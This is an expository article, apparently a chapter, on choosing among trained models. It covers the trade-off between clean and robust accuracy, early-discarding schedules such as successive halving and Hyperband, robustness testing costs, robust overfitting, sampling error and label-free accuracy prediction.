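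A clinic may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to forecast the share of pictures from a new camera. Setting that rate still takes judgement, since raising the target from 8 to 11 changes the choice from B to C. The clinic also has to decide how to measure the size of a shift. Cetinkaya and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, for changes in how common each class is, such as a higher proportion of diseased eyes. Their fragility score therefore gives no guarantee about a new camera that changes the pictures themselves.

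### Publishing two numbers and choosing one model

*VanillaBench* reports the loss in clean accuracy beside robust accuracy and deliberately does not combine them, because any single score hides information. This is a good policy for a public benchmark. A bank that expects constant fraud and a museum that sorts old photographs have different values of $p$ and $k$, and a published average would impose one weight on both. An average also hides the two accuracies behind it. A score of 87% under equal weights could come from accuracies of 90% and 84%, like C's, or from 99% and 75%.

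Some reasonable candidates are never selected, whatever the weight. Suppose a fifth candidate has 91% clean and 82% shifted accuracy. It is on the Pareto front, but it beats B only when the weight is above 50% and beats C only when the weight is below 33%, so no weight selects it. A floor of 81% on shifted accuracy would select it. Gilmer and colleagues give a real example. Their M-PGD model has higher clean accuracy than the model trained with logit pairing and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one, but it is not the best choice at any rate of attack. This doesn't matter if expected loss describes the job correctly. But if the job has a minimum standard, a weighted score may discard the best candidate that meets it.

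Anyone who has to install one model must settle the trade-off. Choosing B over A and C implies a weight on robustness between 13% and 43%, even if the person choosing never thought of a weight. *VanillaBench* compares a 2-point loss of accuracy to an insurance premium that may be worth paying. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an attack is ($p$) and how much damage it would do ($k$). Developers can record the two accuracies separately and state the weight or floor they used to choose.

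### When nobody knows how common the shift will be

A developer without a reliable estimate of $p$ can report the range of weights over which each candidate wins. For the invented candidates, A wins below 13%, B from 13% to 43%, and C above 43%. It helps to convert these ranges into shares of shifted inputs, which people who know the job can judge more easily:

| Relative cost of an error on a shifted input ($k$) | A wins if $p$ is | B wins if $p$ is | C wins if $p$ is |
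|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 13% | 13% to 43% | above 43% |
| 10 | below 1.5% | 1.5% to 7% | above 7% |
| 100 | below 0.15% | 0.15% to 0.74% | above 0.74% |

A clinic often needs only a rough estimate of the new camera's share of its pictures. If errors on those pictures are ten times as bad as errors on the others, B is the right choice for any share between 2% and 6%. If the clinic can't tell whether the share will be 1% or 10%, any of the three candidates could be the right choice, and counting the new camera's pictures for a few weeks may be more useful than training another model.

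The break-even weights are uncertain too. With 500 shifted images, and treating the clean accuracies as exact, the 20-point gap between A and B has a 95% interval of about 14.5 to 25.5 points, which puts their break-even weight at roughly 11% to 17%. The 4-point gap between B and C could be nearly 9 points, which would put their break-even weight at about 25%, or C might not be more robust than B. Testing the models on the same images and comparing their results on each one usually narrows these intervals.

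If the clinic must choose before it can learn more, it can compare the furthest each candidate could fall behind the best one in weighted accuracy. B is never more than 4 points behind, whatever the weight. C can fall 6 points behind if no inputs are shifted, and A can fall 24 points behind if all of them are.

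## How screening discards candidates early

Weights and floors only help with candidates whose accuracies the developer has measured, and measuring them all usually takes too much compute. *The unreasonable effectiveness of early discarding after one epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem partly on a benchmark with nine hyperparameters. These are settings a developer fixes before training, such as the size of each layer and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's parameters. Each hyperparameter has two to six options, which gives 62,208 combinations. Training a network with each combination for 100 epochs would take about 6.2 million passes through the data. The networks in this benchmark are very small, and larger ones would need more compute for each pass.

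Developers therefore *screen* candidates, which means testing many of them with little compute and using more only on those that pass. *Early discarding* means dropping a candidate before fully training or testing it. The scores at that point are usually ordinary validation scores, so a developer may drop most candidates before weighing clean accuracy against robustness.

### Successive halving

Suppose a developer has 16 candidates and each needs 16 units of training, where a unit could be an epoch or an hour on one processor. In *successive halving*, the developer trains all 16 for 1 unit, ranks them on validation data and drops the worse half. The best eight continue to 2 units, the best four of those to 4, the best two to 8 and the last one to 16.

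| Round | Candidates | Trained up to (units) | New training in this round (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 units, compared with 256 for training every candidate fully. This assumes that the developer saves each network and resumes its training in the next round. Restarting from scratch each time would bring the total to 80.

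The developer can also discard a larger share of the candidates at each check. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a general version in which the best $1/\eta$ of the candidates pass each check, or *rung*, and the amount of training per candidate grows by a factor of $\eta$ from one rung to the next. With $\eta=4$, the 16 candidates need 40 units. With $\eta=16$, only one candidate survives the first check and the total is 31. That is only 17 units fewer than halving needs, because the first round takes 16 units and finishing the winner takes 15 under either schedule. Halving uses the extra 17 units to give seven other candidates at least one more round of training.

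Jamieson and Talwalkar, who applied successive halving to hyperparameters in 2016, proved that it returns the best candidate if the total amount of training is large enough, according to *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020). But the developer doesn't know in advance how much is enough. With a fixed amount of training, starting with many candidates means cutting good ones too soon, and starting with few means training poor ones for a long time.

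### Hyperband and other schedules

*Hyperband* avoids choosing one starting number. It runs successive halving several times with new candidates, and each run starts with a later first cut and usually fewer candidates. For a maximum of 16 units and $\eta=2$, the formula that Huang and colleagues give produces these runs:

| Run | New candidates | Training before the first cut (units) |
|---|---|---|
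| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 (no early discarding) |

A candidate that looks good only after 8 units is safe in the last two runs, but these contain only 10 of the 43 candidates. Hyperband therefore protects some candidates that improve slowly, but most of them can still be discarded early.

Plain Hyperband picks its candidates at random. A variant called BOHB fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose better ones. Huang and colleagues object that Hyperband aims only to find the best candidate, so it may supply poor data about the others. If so, a misleading early score could eliminate a good candidate and also lead BOHB to avoid similar settings.

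Ordinary successive halving also wastes time when many machines work in parallel, because it can't rank a round until the slowest candidate finishes. *Asynchronous successive halving* compares each candidate with those that have already reached the same check, and continues training it if it ranks, for example, in the top half so far. The order of arrival can then affect the result, since a mediocre candidate may pass early, when it has few rivals, but would have failed later.

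*Learning-curve extrapolation* estimates a candidate's final score from its learning curve, a plot of its score against its amount of training. In the version that Egele and colleagues tested, a program fits a curve to the scores so far and estimates the probability that the candidate will finish behind the best one already found. It stops training if this probability reaches a chosen limit, such as 90%. In principle, the method can keep a candidate that is behind but improving quickly.

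The simplest schedule is to train every candidate for the same number of epochs, then finish training only the top few. If that number is one, this is effectively successive halving with all the cuts made after the first epoch.

### How a slow starter gets lost

All of these schedules except extrapolation assume that early rankings largely hold. In an invented example where they don't, a fast starter has an accuracy of $90-20/t$ percent after $t$ units of training, and a slow starter has $94-54/t$ percent.

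| Training (units) | Fast starter (%) | Slow starter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

The slow starter finishes 1.9 points ahead but is behind at every earlier check. If only one of the two can continue, successive halving drops the slow starter, whether the cut comes after 1 unit or after 8. The developer never sees the rest of its curve, and so has no sign that anything went wrong. Egele and colleagues call this tendency to reject slow starters *short-horizon bias*, a term from a 2018 paper by Wu and colleagues.

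If the developer knew the formula of the learning curves and could measure accuracy exactly, they could extrapolate both candidates' final scores from the scores after 1 and 2 units. But if each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the predicted difference between the candidates after 16 units has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is larger than the true difference. The developer would then predict the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. Real learning curves also have no known formula.

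Slow starts can result from the way developers schedule the learning rate. Many lower it during training along a cosine curve. If it falls from a maximum $r$ to zero over $T$ units, the rate after $t$ units is

$$\frac{r}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

In a run of 16 units, the learning rate is still 99% of its maximum after 1 unit and half its maximum after 8. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that a network halfway through such a run is not equivalent to one from a run planned to be half as long. The survey uses this to help explain why rankings of optimizers, the algorithms that calculate each change to the parameters, can flip late in training. One optimizer may lead while the learning rate is high because it tolerates high rates, and another may gain more once the rate falls. Discarding candidates early can therefore favor those that tolerate high learning rates over those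 that would perform better by the end of training.

One remedy is to hold the learning rate constant in the main run and, whenever a comparison is due, train a copy of the network for a short time with a falling rate. The developer compares the copies and continues training the originals. This takes extra compute and may not always be necessary. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tested whether lowering the rate at the end changed the ranking of runs of a 100-million-parameter model with different lengths of warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. The ranking mostly stayed the same. Where it changed, runs with longer warm-ups moved up, so comparisons made before the rate was lowered had underrated the slower starters. The experiment used only one random seed.

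### One epoch compared with a hundred

Egele and colleagues found surprisingly little harm from short-horizon bias, although it is a plausible worry. They used 17 datasets, 13 for classification and four for predicting numbers, with 748 to 70,000 examples each. On each dataset, they drew a random sequence of 200 hyperparameter configurations and applied different schedules to the same sequence. They then trained the three most promising networks for the full 100 epochs, if they had not already been trained that long, and kept the best. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

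Training all 200 networks fully takes 20,000 epochs. Dropping all but three after one epoch takes

$$200\times1+3\times100=500$$

epochs, a fortieth as many. For this saving, one-epoch screening usually gave up little or no predictive performance. The difference was statistically significant on at least four of the classification datasets, so the saving was not always free. Egele and colleagues show the size of these losses only in plots. They also give no count of how often learning curves crossed, even though they argue that one-epoch screening could not work well in general if the curves crossed often.

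The earlier study *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Egelé, Guyon and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail for one of the datasets, which concerns ship propulsion. Successive halving used about a tenth as many epochs as full training and four times as many as one-epoch screening, and all the schedules ended with similar errors. The ranking of the good networks settled after about five epochs. The bad networks kept changing rank until the end, which does no harm because nobody would select them.

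These results can hold even if learning curves cross. On every dataset, some of the networks that were best after 100 epochs were also among the best early on, so screening can discard several excellent networks that start slowly and still return an excellent one that starts fast. A developer who only wants high clean accuracy has little reason to mind if the survivor is about as good as the discarded networks. The developer might mind more if the discarded networks differed from the survivor in some way the score didn't measure.

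The pool of candidates also made screening easier. Egele and colleagues drew the settings for their classification networks from very wide ranges, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. On three of the classification datasets, about 80% of the networks did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, which would leave only about 40 of 200 candidates worth considering. One epoch may be enough to reject a network that has learned nothing, but a developer whose candidates all have sensible settings faces a harder problem. Egele and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the field needed harder and possibly more realistic benchmarks on which one-epoch screening would fail.

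Egele and colleagues claim that more sophisticated schedules add little or no value over a fixed number of epochs. For each type of schedule, they plotted the final error against the total number of epochs and measured the area covered by its Pareto front. The fixed number of epochs covered the largest area on 16 of the 17 datasets. However, they tried all 100 possible numbers of epochs but only eight settings of successive halving and five of each extrapolation method. More settings give a schedule more chances to enlarge its area, partly through luck. They mention that a wider range of settings could have improved the other schedules' fronts.

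Egele and colleagues have stronger evidence against the extrapolation methods they tested. Requiring 95% confidence instead of 50% before dropping a candidate made almost no difference to the amount of training. They suspect that the predictions are overconfident. Even the 95% setting sometimes led to a worse final network.

The 2024 study tested only fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Most of the data were tables, with handwritten digits as the main exception. The study counted epochs rather than hours, although an epoch takes much longer for some configurations than for others. Most importantly, it did not measure robustness. It found that one epoch is often enough to identify a network with good clean accuracy, but that network may not be robust.

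### Results on other models and data

Several newer studies test whether early rankings can be trusted, though none repeats the one-epoch experiment on large networks. In *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) trained 512 networks of each of three designs to predict ad clicks. One design was a mixture of experts, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. They then simulated successive halving 100 times on random sets of 256 networks, discarding none until 10% of the training was complete.

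Keeping more finalists helped a great deal, but it also took more computation. When successive halving returned 32 or more of the 256 networks, the best one was among them in all 100 trials. Returning 32 finalists under the published schedule takes at least 43% of the computation needed to train all the candidates fully, compared with 19% in the invented example with 16 candidates and one winner.

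Lin and colleagues had hoped to avoid discarding slow starters, with less computation, by predicting their learning curves. The predictions were competitive, but the method first needed 8 to 64 complete curves as examples. Using the same computation on more finalists gave better results in every experiment. Prediction could still be worthwhile for a developer who already has complete curves from earlier projects with the same network design.

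Screening can go badly wrong when the developer saves money by training on less data instead of for fewer epochs. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the error of many standard classification methods changes with the number of training examples. About 14% of the learning curves had a significant irregularity, such as an error that rises as data are added. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine.

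Yan and colleagues then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. In the group whose curves rarely crossed, it almost always picked the best or second-best method. In the group whose curves crossed often, it missed both in about 80% of cases when it started with 16 training examples. That is worse than picking one of the five at random, which would miss both 60% of the time. Starting with 59 examples greatly reduced the problem. These results are compatible with the 2024 study of one-epoch screening, which two of the three researchers also worked on. One epoch on a large dataset can involve thousands of examples, while a subset of 16 may be too small to judge a method that needs a lot of data.

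In *ABC* (2018), successive halving on growing samples of the data lost 2% of the best accuracy on average and up to 8%. A rule that used confidence intervals to account for the uncertainty of each score lost 0.24% on average, with a similar saving in time. Successive halving always drops half of the candidates, even if the difference between the last to pass and the first to fail could easily be due to chance. A developer can reduce the risk of losing a good candidate this way by also keeping those that score just below the cutoff.

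*Super Apriel* (2026) compares many configurations of a language model at two sizes, 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. The configurations run at different speeds. At both sizes, their overall ranking was very stable during training. In the larger model, however, rankings fluctuated strongly among the configurations that were best for their speed, so an early choice could differ from the choice at the end of training. The high R² values in the studies of clean and shifted accuracy can mislead a developer with a shortlist in the same way, because a strong correlation across all models can hide changes in the order of the best few.

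*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examines direct preference optimization, a way to fine-tune a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Early rankings of the hyperparameter settings became informative, but several then fluctuated, so the paper recommends no universal stopping point. It uses early scores to decide which settings get more training. For every size of Qwen3, a family of language models, the setting with the lowest validation loss was far from the best on a combined benchmark score, so a developer who screened on validation loss could choose badly even after training every candidate to the end.

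These studies support discarding clearly bad candidates early, but give much less support to picking a single winner early. The sensible compromise is to make the first cut late enough for scores to become informative and to keep several finalists. The right timing and number of finalists depend on the task. A developer can find them by fully training a small random sample of candidates and checking which ones the planned schedule would have dropped.

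### Staged tests in program search

Screening can also reduce testing rather than training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to write and revise programs, and automatically runs each program to score it. Users can arrange the tests in an *evaluation cascade* of increasing difficulty, where a program reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones.

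Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, and the three tests take a second, a minute and an hour. If a tenth of the programs pass the first test and a tenth of those pass the second, the whole cascade takes about 12 hours. Giving every program the hour-long test would take 1,000 hours.

Programs in a cascade are already finished, so none can be a slow starter in the earlier sense, but their results on an easy test may still poorly predict their results on a hard one. A program that handles enormous inputs efficiently may be slower than its rivals on the small inputs of the first stage. If the program that would do best on the final test has a 90% chance of passing each of the two easier tests, and these chances are independent, it has a 19% chance of never reaching the final test.

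A fixed pass mark can let every program through or reject every one, whereas successive halving discards half of the candidates each round however good they are. The order of tests with fixed pass marks affects only the compute used, so a developer can move a demanding test, such as one for robustness, to an earlier stage without changing which programs survive. This can also save compute. Suppose one test takes 1 unit of compute and rejects 10% of programs, while another takes 4 units and rejects 80%. If the results are independent, running the 1-unit test first takes 4.6 units per program on average, and running the 4-unit test first takes 4.2.

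A system like AlphaEvolve builds new programs from earlier successful ones, so when it wrongly rejects a program, it also loses any improvements it would have built from that program.

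## Testing robustness in the early rounds

Successive halving normally ranks candidates by clean accuracy. A developer who also cares about robustness can test it in every round, test it only among the finalists, or use a substitute that takes less compute early and the full test at the end. The right choice depends on how much compute the full test requires and how well an early result predicts the final one.

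### What testing costs and what delay loses

Testing on labelled pictures from a new camera takes no more computation than a clean test, because each picture needs only one forward pass (one calculation of the network's output). Attacks take much more computation. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested 6,466 small image networks with four attacks. One made 40 successive small changes to each picture, and another, Square Attack, tried up to 5,000 random changes.

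The table shows roughly how much compute a test on 1,000 images takes, measured in epochs of ordinary training on 50,000 images. A backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the image or the network, counts as two forward passes. The last column applies to the earlier example of successive halving with 16 candidates, where testing every remaining candidate in each of the five rounds takes 31 tests.

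| Test | Forward passes per image | Cost of one test (epochs) | Cost of 31 tests (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or shifted accuracy | 1 | 0.007 | 0.2 |
| One-step attack | 4 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| 15 corruptions at five severities | 75 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 40-step attack | 120 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Square Attack | up to 5,000 | up to 33 | up to 1,033 |

If each unit of training in that example is one epoch, training takes 48 epochs. Running a 40-step attack in every round adds about 50% to the computation, while Square Attack could take over 20 times as much computation as the training. Developers therefore have good reason to save the most thorough attacks for a few finalists. They have much less reason to delay testing shifted accuracy once they have the labelled pictures.

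A developer who tests robustness only in the finalists may already have eliminated the most robust candidates. Suppose the developer ranks the four invented candidates by clean accuracy and keeps the top two, A and B. This eliminates C, which has 90% clean accuracy and 84% shifted accuracy. If the job requires shifted accuracy of at least 82%, neither finalist qualifies. An early test would have revealed C's advantage, even if the developer had not yet decided whether a low score should eliminate a candidate.

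Eliminating candidates early based on clean accuracy can be especially harmful when they have different network designs. Jung and colleagues found that mean accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of parameters. A developer who has discarded the robust designs can't make up that difference by training the remaining ones for longer. However, these networks had only ordinary training, and the best designs may differ after adversarial training. Some attacks also changed pixels by as little as 0.1/255, so the figures are not comparable with accuracies at the usual limit of 8/255.

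### Cheaper adversarial training as a substitute

When the candidates need adversarial training, the training itself usually costs more than the tests. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, studied whether a cheaper form of adversarial training could identify good settings for an expensive one. Their cheapest version uses a one-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full limit $\epsilon$ in whichever direction initially raises the loss:

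$$x'=x+\epsilon\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

The slower version takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. On ImageNet, using one step instead of 20 reduced training time by a median of 54% and at most 83%. The reduction varied because the settings also determined how much of the training used attacked images.

Mendes and colleagues tested three networks, one each for ImageNet, SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10. They varied up to nine hyperparameters, the attacker's limit, the number of epochs (1 to 16) and the number of attack steps in training (1, 5, 10 or 20). The resulting 19,208 configurations took about 50,000 GPU-hours. They then compared each setting's errors after adversarial training with fewer attack steps to its errors after the 20-step version.

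With one-step training, the correlation was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.95 on ImageNet, although the attacker's limit on ImageNet was only 2/255 or 4/255. On SVHN, it was about 0.7 at a limit of 4/255 and fell as low as 0.53 at 8/255. Training with five or ten steps was more dependable, with correlations always above 0.8 and usually above 0.9.

If the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, a substitute with a correlation of 0.95 picks the better of two random settings about 90% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.53 does so about 68% of the time. These rates would be lower on a shortlist of similar settings. On SVHN, a developer could use one-step training to remove clearly bad settings, but it would be a poor way to choose the best one.

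The substitute still sped up the search. Mendes and colleagues used taKG, an existing search program that builds a statistical model of the results and chooses which setting to try next and how much computation to use on it. They let it vary the numbers of epochs and attack steps. It minimized the average of clean error and error under attack, so robustness had a weight of 50% from the start. The table shows how many times faster taKG found a setting as good as each other method's final one.

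| Compared with | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| taKG, varying only the number of epochs | 2.1 | 1.28 |
| Hyperband, varying only the number of epochs | 3.7 | 1.97 |
| A model-based search that trains every setting fully | 5.4 | 2.45 |

The first row is the fairest test of substituting weaker attacks, because only the option to use them differs. The gain was larger on SVHN, where the correlations were weaker. This is possible because taKG estimates how informative a low-compute result is and can follow it with an evaluation that uses more compute, whereas a fixed cutoff would discard the setting immediately. On CIFAR-10, the search took 22 hours instead of 32. Varying only the attack steps worked worse than varying only the epochs, so weaker attacks are a useful addition to short training runs but a poor replacement for them.

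### Settings that suit one kind of training and not the other

A plan that needs even less computation is to choose hyperparameters with ordinary training and reuse them for adversarial training. Mendes and colleagues could test this plan because they usually trained their networks in two phases, first ordinary and then adversarial. They compared using the same learning rate, batch size and momentum in both phases with choosing them separately for each phase. (The batch size is the number of examples used for each update, and momentum carries part of one update over into the next.) Choosing them separately raised the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560.

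With separate settings, the best configuration had on average 9% less clean error when optimized for clean error, and 5% less error under attack when optimized for that. These are relative reductions, so a 5% reduction would take an error of 50% to 47.5%. The largest reduction was about 30%, on SVHN. The abstract's figures are much larger, at up to 80% for clean error and 43% for error under attack, but they are measured against arbitrary settings for the first phase. A developer who had already tuned both phases together should expect a smaller gain.

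In the first phase, the network learns the task starting from random parameters, and a high learning rate can speed this up. By the adversarial phase, it already classifies ordinary images and needs relatively small adjustments to resist the attack. In the ten cases where separate settings helped most, the better networks used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. The best settings can also depend on the attacker's limit, since a larger limit usually reduces clean accuracy more.

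Screening settings with ordinary training can therefore discard one that would have worked well in the adversarial phase. The developer can avoid this by using ordinary training to choose only the first-phase settings, then running a separate, short search for the adversarial phase from the same saved network. This search takes much less compute than trying all combinations, but it can miss pairs of settings that only work well together.

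### Robustness that disappears during training

Even an accurate early measurement can be a poor guide to the finished network. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy jumped just after the first cut, then declined for most of the remaining training. The table compares each network at its most robust point with the same network at the end:

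| Dataset and limit per pixel | Robust accuracy at peak (%) | Robust accuracy at end (%) | Clean accuracy at peak (%) | Clean accuracy at end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

"Peak" here means the peak of robust accuracy. On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by about 7 or 8 points, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would keep the less robust version. Robust accuracy on the training images kept improving, so a developer can detect the loss only by attacking held-out images. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published model, whose scores fluctuated a lot.

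To fix this, a developer can save versions of a model during training and choose among them by attacking each one on validation images. Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 validation images from CIFAR-10. The version they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, while the best version they had saved had 53.3%. In successive halving, a developer can compare candidates by their best saved versions so far. A developer who tests only after the last epoch could reject a candidate whose earlier version was the best of all.

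The timing of the measurement can also decide which training method looks better. Rice and colleagues found that the most robust saved version of a network trained with the 2017 adversarial training method had 57.7% robust accuracy. The best published result for TRADES, with the same network design and attack, was 56.6%, from a network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Some of the advantage attributed to TRADES may therefore have come from stopping at a better time. In 2025, Li and colleagues saw robust accuracy rise and fall during fine-tuning, even without adversarial training.

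One-step adversarial training can also fail suddenly, when the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses almost all resistance to stronger ones. A one-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction it first rises. The network can instead learn a loss that rises for small changes to the image and drops again by the end of the step, so images between the original and the one it trained on still fool it. The training program then reports high robust accuracy even though stronger attacks still succeed.

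Rice and colleagues saw this collapse on CIFAR-10 when they trained for a long time with a step of 10/255. A step of 7/255 prevented it, but robust accuracy still fell gradually late in training. Running a multi-step attack on a small batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse. Mendes and colleagues say that one-step training was a worse substitute at larger limits partly because of the same kind of failure. A developer who screens with one-step training should therefore run this check before trusting a ranking, whether high or low.

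### Weak attacks and narrow tests

A weak attack during testing can make a fragile model look robust. Most attacks use the network's gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. If a defence makes the gradients tiny or erratic, they no longer give the attack a useful direction, and it fails even though there are changes that would fool the network. Rice and colleagues note that stronger attacks defeated many early defences that depended on this effect.

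Suppose candidate E keeps 70% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 20% under a strong one, while candidate F keeps 60% and 50% under the same attacks. A developer who screens with the one-step attack would rank E first and might discard F. Adding an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack with a small number of queries, can catch some candidates that, like E, do much worse under a strong attack.

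A weak attack is useful for finding failures. If it reduces a candidate's accuracy to 35%, a stronger attack cannot raise it to a required 50%, so the developer doesn't need to run the slower, stronger attack on that version. For a candidate that passes, the strong attack only has to try the images on which the weak attack failed. If 550 of 1,000 test images remain, this saves 45% of the strong attack's computation. A partly trained candidate that fails may still improve with more training, particularly if its learning rate has not yet fallen.

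An early test also has to cover the relevant kinds of perturbation. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of network designs changed less between strengths of one attack than between different attacks. Rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a developer who tests only for blur may discard the designs that are most robust to noise. For the same amount of compute, testing 100 images with each of ten relevant corruptions is probably more useful than testing 1,000 images with one.

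Jung and colleagues also tried to predict robustness without running any attack. They measured how strongly a network's output responds to tiny changes in the input, and how curved its loss is around an input. Both measures agreed well with the rankings under very small perturbations but not under larger ones. A developer who expects small perturbations could use these measures to choose a few designs for further testing.

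### Luck in small test samples

Testing in every round means making many decisions from small samples. For a candidate with 80% accuracy on 500 randomly chosen items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If the developer tests two candidates on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2$ times as large, about 2.5 points. A candidate that is truly 3 points better will then score lower about 12% of the time. It would take about 960 items per candidate to reduce this risk to 5%.

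This matters when choosing between a strong attack and a weak one. Suppose the strong attack takes ten times as much compute per image, so the developer can test only 50 images instead of 500. The better candidate in the example would then score lower about 35% of the time. A weaker attack on more images can give a better ranking, provided it doesn't favour some candidates in the way just described.

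Testing both candidates on the same items usually helps a lot at no extra cost. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores. Only the items on which exactly one candidate is right matter. If these make up a share $u$ of the items and the true difference in accuracy is $\delta$, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{u-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

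Suppose only the better candidate is right on 6.5% of the items and only the other is right on 3.5%. Then $u$ is 10%, $\delta$ is 3%, and 500 items give a standard error of 1.4 points. The better candidate now gets the lower score less than 2% of the time. If the two candidates' errors were unrelated, $u$ would be about 32% and pairing would give no improvement. In practice, some of the same images are hard for most candidates, so their errors overlap. For attacks, the developer should use the same starting images but optimize the attack separately against each candidate.

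Even when all the candidates are tested on the same images, the winner of a large group may have won partly by luck. If 16 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the highest score on 500 images will be about 83% on average. The developer could mistake this for a real advantage, or conclude that the winner meets a floor of 82%. If later rounds reuse the same images, the winner keeps its lucky advantage, so the finalists need to be tested on new images.

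The problem becomes severe when robustness depends on a rare group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to correct image classifiers that relied on misleading cues. One task was to recognize blond hair, but almost all the blond people in the training images were women. In most of their experiments, each rare group, such as blond men, had eight training images and two validation images. They usually chose settings by validation accuracy averaged over four groups, so one validation image from a rare group could change the score by 12.5 points.

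If one candidate is right on 80% of such people and another on 50%, the better one wins a two-picture test only 56% of the time. They tie 33% of the time, and the worse one wins the remaining 11%. This assumes their errors are unrelated.

Delzer and Bender saw such mistakes in practice. One correction method removes the signal for the misleading cue, in this case gender, from a chosen layer of the network. In a version of the hair-colour task where only blond men were rare, the validation score was best at the first layer, but accuracy on the much larger test set was highest at the sixth. They warn that a robust model could be dropped because of a single picture. On simple artificial images, the same layer did best on the validation and test data, so two pictures can sometimes be enough if a group's members all look much alike.

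To estimate an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 5 points, a developer needs 64 pictures from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, random collection would take about 6,400 pictures, so looking for pictures from the group directly is usually better.

### Ranking candidates without labels

A developer may have thousands of pictures from a new source but no time to label them. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on such pictures from its outputs. One of them is average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 90% of labelled clean data, this method finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers on those data exceed. If only 75% of its answers on the new pictures exceed the same level, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method, agreement, uses the share of new pictures on which different models give the same answer.

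Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for an unrelated order and −1 for the reverse order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
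|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected images | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Accuracy on the worst group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked well on artificial corruption but were much less reliable on natural changes. On Camelyon17, agreement tended to rank the worst models highest. Two other methods were effective there, but a developer without labels can't tell which method to trust. Clean accuracy already ranks models well on ImageNet-V2, so the predictions add little there. The developer needs the predictions more on Camelyon17, where they are much less reliable.

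Misleading cues probably explain many of the failures. A model that associates blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond, and other models that learned the same association will make the same prediction. Yu and colleagues found support for this explanation when they grouped pictures by the object shown, with no misleading cue. Most of the methods they tried ranked the models fairly well in that test.

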